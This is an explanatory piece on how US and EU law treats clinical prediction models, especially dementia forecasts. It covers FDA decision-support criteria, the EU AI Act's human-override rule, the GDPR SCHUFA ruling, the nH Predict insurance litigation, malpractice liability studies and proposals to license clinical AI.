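The company that sells a prediction model, the neurologist who uses it and the insurer that pays for the resulting care are subject to different laws. Device law controls what the company may sell and what it must disclose. Courts apply malpractice law to the neurologist's care after something has gone wrong. Neither body of law currently requires a neurologist in the United States or the European Union to follow a model's forecast, but both affect how easily the neurologist can depart from it.

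### The FDA's four criteria

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern of measurements such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
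3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies these criteria. The FDA published this non-binding guidance on 6 January and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. In the FDA's reading, software meets the third criterion if it gives a list of options, but not if it gives a single specific output or directive. Under the new guidance, however, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules (a policy called enforcement discretion) if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

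Law firms have described the change differently. Arnall Golden Gregory writes in *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* that software predicting cardiovascular risk from established clinical data can qualify as non-device software. But the FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, list the same example as meeting every criterion except the third. On their account it is still a device, and the FDA could resume enforcing the rules without action by Congress. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) is closer to the agency's position, describing a softer stance on single recommendations within the same overall approach.

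The FDA now considers automation bias and urgency under the fourth criterion. It reasons that people rely too much on automated suggestions when they have no time to consider anything else, so software for urgent decisions can't meet this criterion. It also considers how automated the software is. A five-year dementia forecast isn't urgent, which helps its developer meet the criterion. However, the criterion depends mainly on what the developer intends, and a neurologist with a full waiting room may have as little time to review the forecast as a physician in an emergency. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether users can follow the explanation.

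### How the FDA would class two dementia models

A model that analyses an MRI scan fails the first criterion, no matter how good the explanation it provides. Even measuring the hippocampus counts as analysing an image. BrainSee is therefore a device, and under its label, the physician makes the decisions.

A calculator that uses only medical records and test scores is harder to classify. The FDA hasn't published a ruling on one for dementia, so the table relies on the agency's general examples.

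| Software | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts dementia from an MRI scan | Device under FDA oversight | Analyses a medical image |
| Calculates a five-year risk from age and recorded test scores, and shows its workings | Device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules | Gives a single output |
| Makes the same calculation but hides its workings | Device under FDA oversight | The physician can't review the basis |
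| Gives the same risk directly to patients | Device, under separate FDA policies | The user isn't a health professional |
| Lists follow-up options for the physician, with reasons | Not a device | Meets all four criteria |

The second row is based on two of the FDA's examples, the cardiovascular calculator and software that estimates the risk of death within a year of a lung transplant. In a third example, from dementia care, the agency would tolerate software that uses the diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and preferences of someone with cognitive impairment to draft a treatment plan, as long as a professional reviews and finalises the plan. The agency would still oversee the software if it also analysed PET scans.

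Small changes to the inputs could move a calculator from one row to another. A version of the DSI that measures the scan itself belongs in the first row. If a radiologist or a separate authorised program has already measured the hippocampus, the reported number is probably medical information, and the DSI could move to the second row. An APOE result in the patient's record might also be acceptable, since the FDA allows software to use a recorded result for BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Raw genetic sequences are not acceptable inputs. Blood test results might not be acceptable either if the physician had used the test on people outside its authorised group, such as those without symptoms.

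Hidden workings are a bigger obstacle. The FDA describes a program, trained on 100,000 cases, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The program still counts as a device because its maker doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the training data or the variables that most influenced each recommendation. PredictND's chart of each variable's contribution would help a dementia calculator meet this disclosure standard.

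Under the exemption, the maker of a transparent calculator could sell it without any FDA review of its accuracy, while Darmiyan had to submit a validation study and agree to do another after BrainSee went on sale. A neurologist can check a recall score more easily than a program's analysis of a scan, which partly justifies the difference. But false reassurance from a calculator does a patient just as much harm, and seeing how a formula works doesn't establish that its predictions are right.

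### The power to override under Europe's AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives physicians a more explicit power to override the software. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it in a particular situation. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

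According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the vast majority of AI medical devices count as high-risk in the EU because an outside body must assess them. EU device law generally requires this assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, whether or not it reads a scan. The calculator that the FDA would tolerate could therefore face the full European rules, unless its formula is too simple to count as AI.

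These rules don't yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. A dementia model already on the market by then doesn't have to meet them until its developer significantly changes the design. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

The rules start on 2 December 2027 for other high-risk uses, including systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services such as healthcare. A health service that used a dementia score to decide who could have an amyloid test might therefore have to comply before a clinic that used the same score as advice.

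Medical devices may yet leave this system. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) records the industry's disappointment that the July changes didn't let it follow device law alone. A separate proposal, not yet adopted, would largely allow that. The German Medical Association (2026) opposes the proposal because of the risk to patient safety. If it goes ahead, the association wants the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14, written into device law.

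Article 14 also has limits. A developer can supply a button that cancels a flag, but the clinic decides whether the neurologist has time to use it. The legal study *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that, by focusing on developers, the Act does too little about how design and context cause the bias. The duty is also hard to enforce, because a patient's notes rarely show whether the neurologist thought about a flag before accepting it.

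### When the score is the decision

European data protection law already applies to these scores. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but they come with safeguards, including the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

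A company could try to avoid Article 22 by calculating a score and leaving the decision to somebody else. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a probability, and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the probability was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have had no effective protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the law wouldn't have required the agency to explain it.

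A dementia score is also a probability about a person's future. If a company calculates the score and a health service offers neurology appointments almost only to people above a cut-off, someone below it loses the chance to see a neurologist without any human considering her case. This is close to what happened to the loan applicant, and a court could well treat the score as the decision. If it did, the service would need her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, because the score uses health data.

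The 72-year-old woman with amnestic MCI is in a different position because her neurologist has examined her and can reject the flag, so the score is only advisory. The SCHUFA ruling also concerned contracts, and a forecast may not affect her significantly until somebody acts on it.

The difficult cases lie in between. A high rate of agreement between neurologists and a model wouldn't prove that they draw strongly on it, since both may be right about the same patients. A record of the forecasts the neurologists made before seeing the model's would be better evidence. If they abandoned nearly every forecast that differed from the model's, it would be hard to defend calling the score "advice".

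### The nH Predict litigation

Whoever pays for care can also use a forecast to override a physician. The US government pays private Medicare Advantage plans to insure people on Medicare, most of whom are 65 or over. In November 2023, the estates of two members sued UnitedHealth, the largest provider of these plans, in federal court in Minnesota. The case concerns nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital.

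The estates allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to override treating physicians and stop paying for care too early. According to the complaint, Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle, and his family spent about $150,000 on care after the insurer stopped paying. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. The company describes nH Predict as a guide to the help a patient may need and says coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms.

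The complaint's best-known figure is a 90% error rate, which is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of members appeal. At that rate, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and the other 99,800 denials would go unchecked. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure doesn't show how often the program is wrong.

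The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the program predicted. If that is right, the prediction determined the length of stay in practice, whatever the company called it. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating more of its reviews over the same period, but the timing doesn't prove that nH Predict caused the rise.

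In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law displaces them. He let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith continue because the plan's documents had promised that clinical staff or physicians would make the decisions. At this stage, a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that they are.

Medicare began tightening its rules before the lawsuit. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances, including the physician's recommendations. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare added that a plan may use software to predict the length of a stay but can't end care based on that prediction alone. Later that year it proposed more safeguards for AI, but it didn't adopt them in its April 2025 rule.

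Several states have passed their own laws. In California, since January 2025, only a physician or another competent licensed professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. Arizona requires a medical director to review such denials individually. Texas bars companies that review claims from using automated systems to make these denials, even in part. But federal law displaces most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so these laws mainly protect people with other kinds of insurance.

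The rules apply to refusals, so an insurer could still approve an amyloid test automatically whenever a model flags a patient. To refuse the woman's test because the model had cleared her, the insurer would usually need a clinician to review her case, though the review may be brief. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that physicians at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of some 300,000 refusals. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process.

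### Who answers for a wrong forecast

If the neurologist sets aside the software's flag and the woman develops dementia, to win a malpractice case in the United States she would generally have to show that the neurologist fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent neurologist would have done, and that this harmed her. A wrong forecast alone isn't enough. Harm would be hard to prove. She might argue that she missed the stage when she could have taken lecanemab, but experts disagree about how much the drug would have helped. Some states also bar claims a fixed number of years after the alleged error, and that period can end before a five-year forecast proves right or wrong.

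In 2019, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen pointed out that this system favours caution, because a physician who follows the standard of care is usually safe from liability even if an AI recommended something better. They concluded that the legally safest use of AI is to confirm what the physician would have done anyway, which wastes much of the value of a model that is right when physicians are wrong.

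Experiments with mock jurors suggest that an AI's advice also changes how people judge the physician. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults about a physician whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. The physician could reduce the risk of liability by accepting the AI's advice to give standard care, but rejecting its advice to give unusual care offered no similar protection.

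For *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues told 1,334 people about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

| Use of AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
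| The AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Overriding a correct AI raised the share by about 17 percentage points for the brain bleed and 14 for the cancer, compared with having no AI. Agreeing with a mistaken AI gave little or no protection, since the small drops in the second row could be due to chance. Participants were more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong.

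These participants read short descriptions and didn't hear experts or debate with other jurors. The radiologist had also missed something visible on the scan, while a neurologist who predicts stability may not have missed anything. Even so, a neurologist who rejects a flag should record the reason and the model's predictive value. A jury might judge the decision differently if it knew that 37 of every 100 flagged patients stay free of dementia.

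Of the 1,000 patients at the hypothetical clinic, the neurologist doubts the software's flags on 208, and 96 of those 208 will develop dementia. If the neurologist overrode the flags, each of the 96 would have a record showing that the software was right and the neurologist wrong. Accepting the flags would mean an unnecessary test or needless worry for the other 112, which rarely leads to a lawsuit. A neurologist who fears being sued will therefore accept most flags, and will also warn any patient who seems likely to decline even though the model cleared them.

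Treating a patient as high-risk whenever either the physician or the model predicts progression would catch 276 of the 300 progressors and raise 252 false alarms. This rule would be right for 72% of patients, compared with 80% for the model alone. It makes sense only if a miss is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. Some patients would weigh the two errors that way, but fear of a lawsuit is a poor reason to apply that weighting to everyone.

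The developer may also be liable for a wrong forecast. In the United States, a company can often defend itself by showing that it properly warned the physician, so a label that leaves every decision to the physician also protects the company. A revised EU directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, will make claims against developers easier. It treats software as a product, and if a case is so technical that the patient would struggle to prove a defect, a court can presume one. That presumption would help a patient harmed by faulty software, but a well-calibrated model isn't defective just because one of its forecasts was wrong.

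### Licensing AI to practise

All these rules assume that a human makes, or should make, the clinical decision. Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors argued in *JAMA* that requiring physician oversight can make care worse, but a system without a physician would need another way to establish who may practise and who is responsible.

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2026), Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra propose licensing autonomous clinical AI much as regulators license clinicians. A system would have to demonstrate competence and work within a defined scope of practice, under continuing oversight. Device regulation suits a program with one fixed purpose, such as BrainSee, better than one that can question patients, diagnose them and choose treatments.

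In January 2026, Utah began something similar on a small scale, letting an AI system from Doctronic renew certain prescriptions without a physician. Physicians had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the company took out malpractice insurance covering the system. The insurance settles in advance who pays for a mistake, which the law on dementia models doesn't.

A five-year forecast takes much longer to check than a renewal, which a physician can check the same day. A licensing board could therefore start by checking forecasts against old records, then grant a narrow licence and wait for results from new patients. The best candidate for that licence at present would be telling people with a very low DSI that they are unlikely to progress within the next year or two. In PredictND, four of the 185 people with such scores progressed. With so few patients, the true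 rate could be as high as about 5%, so the board would have to decide whether it was acceptable to falsely reassure one person in 20 without a physician examining them.
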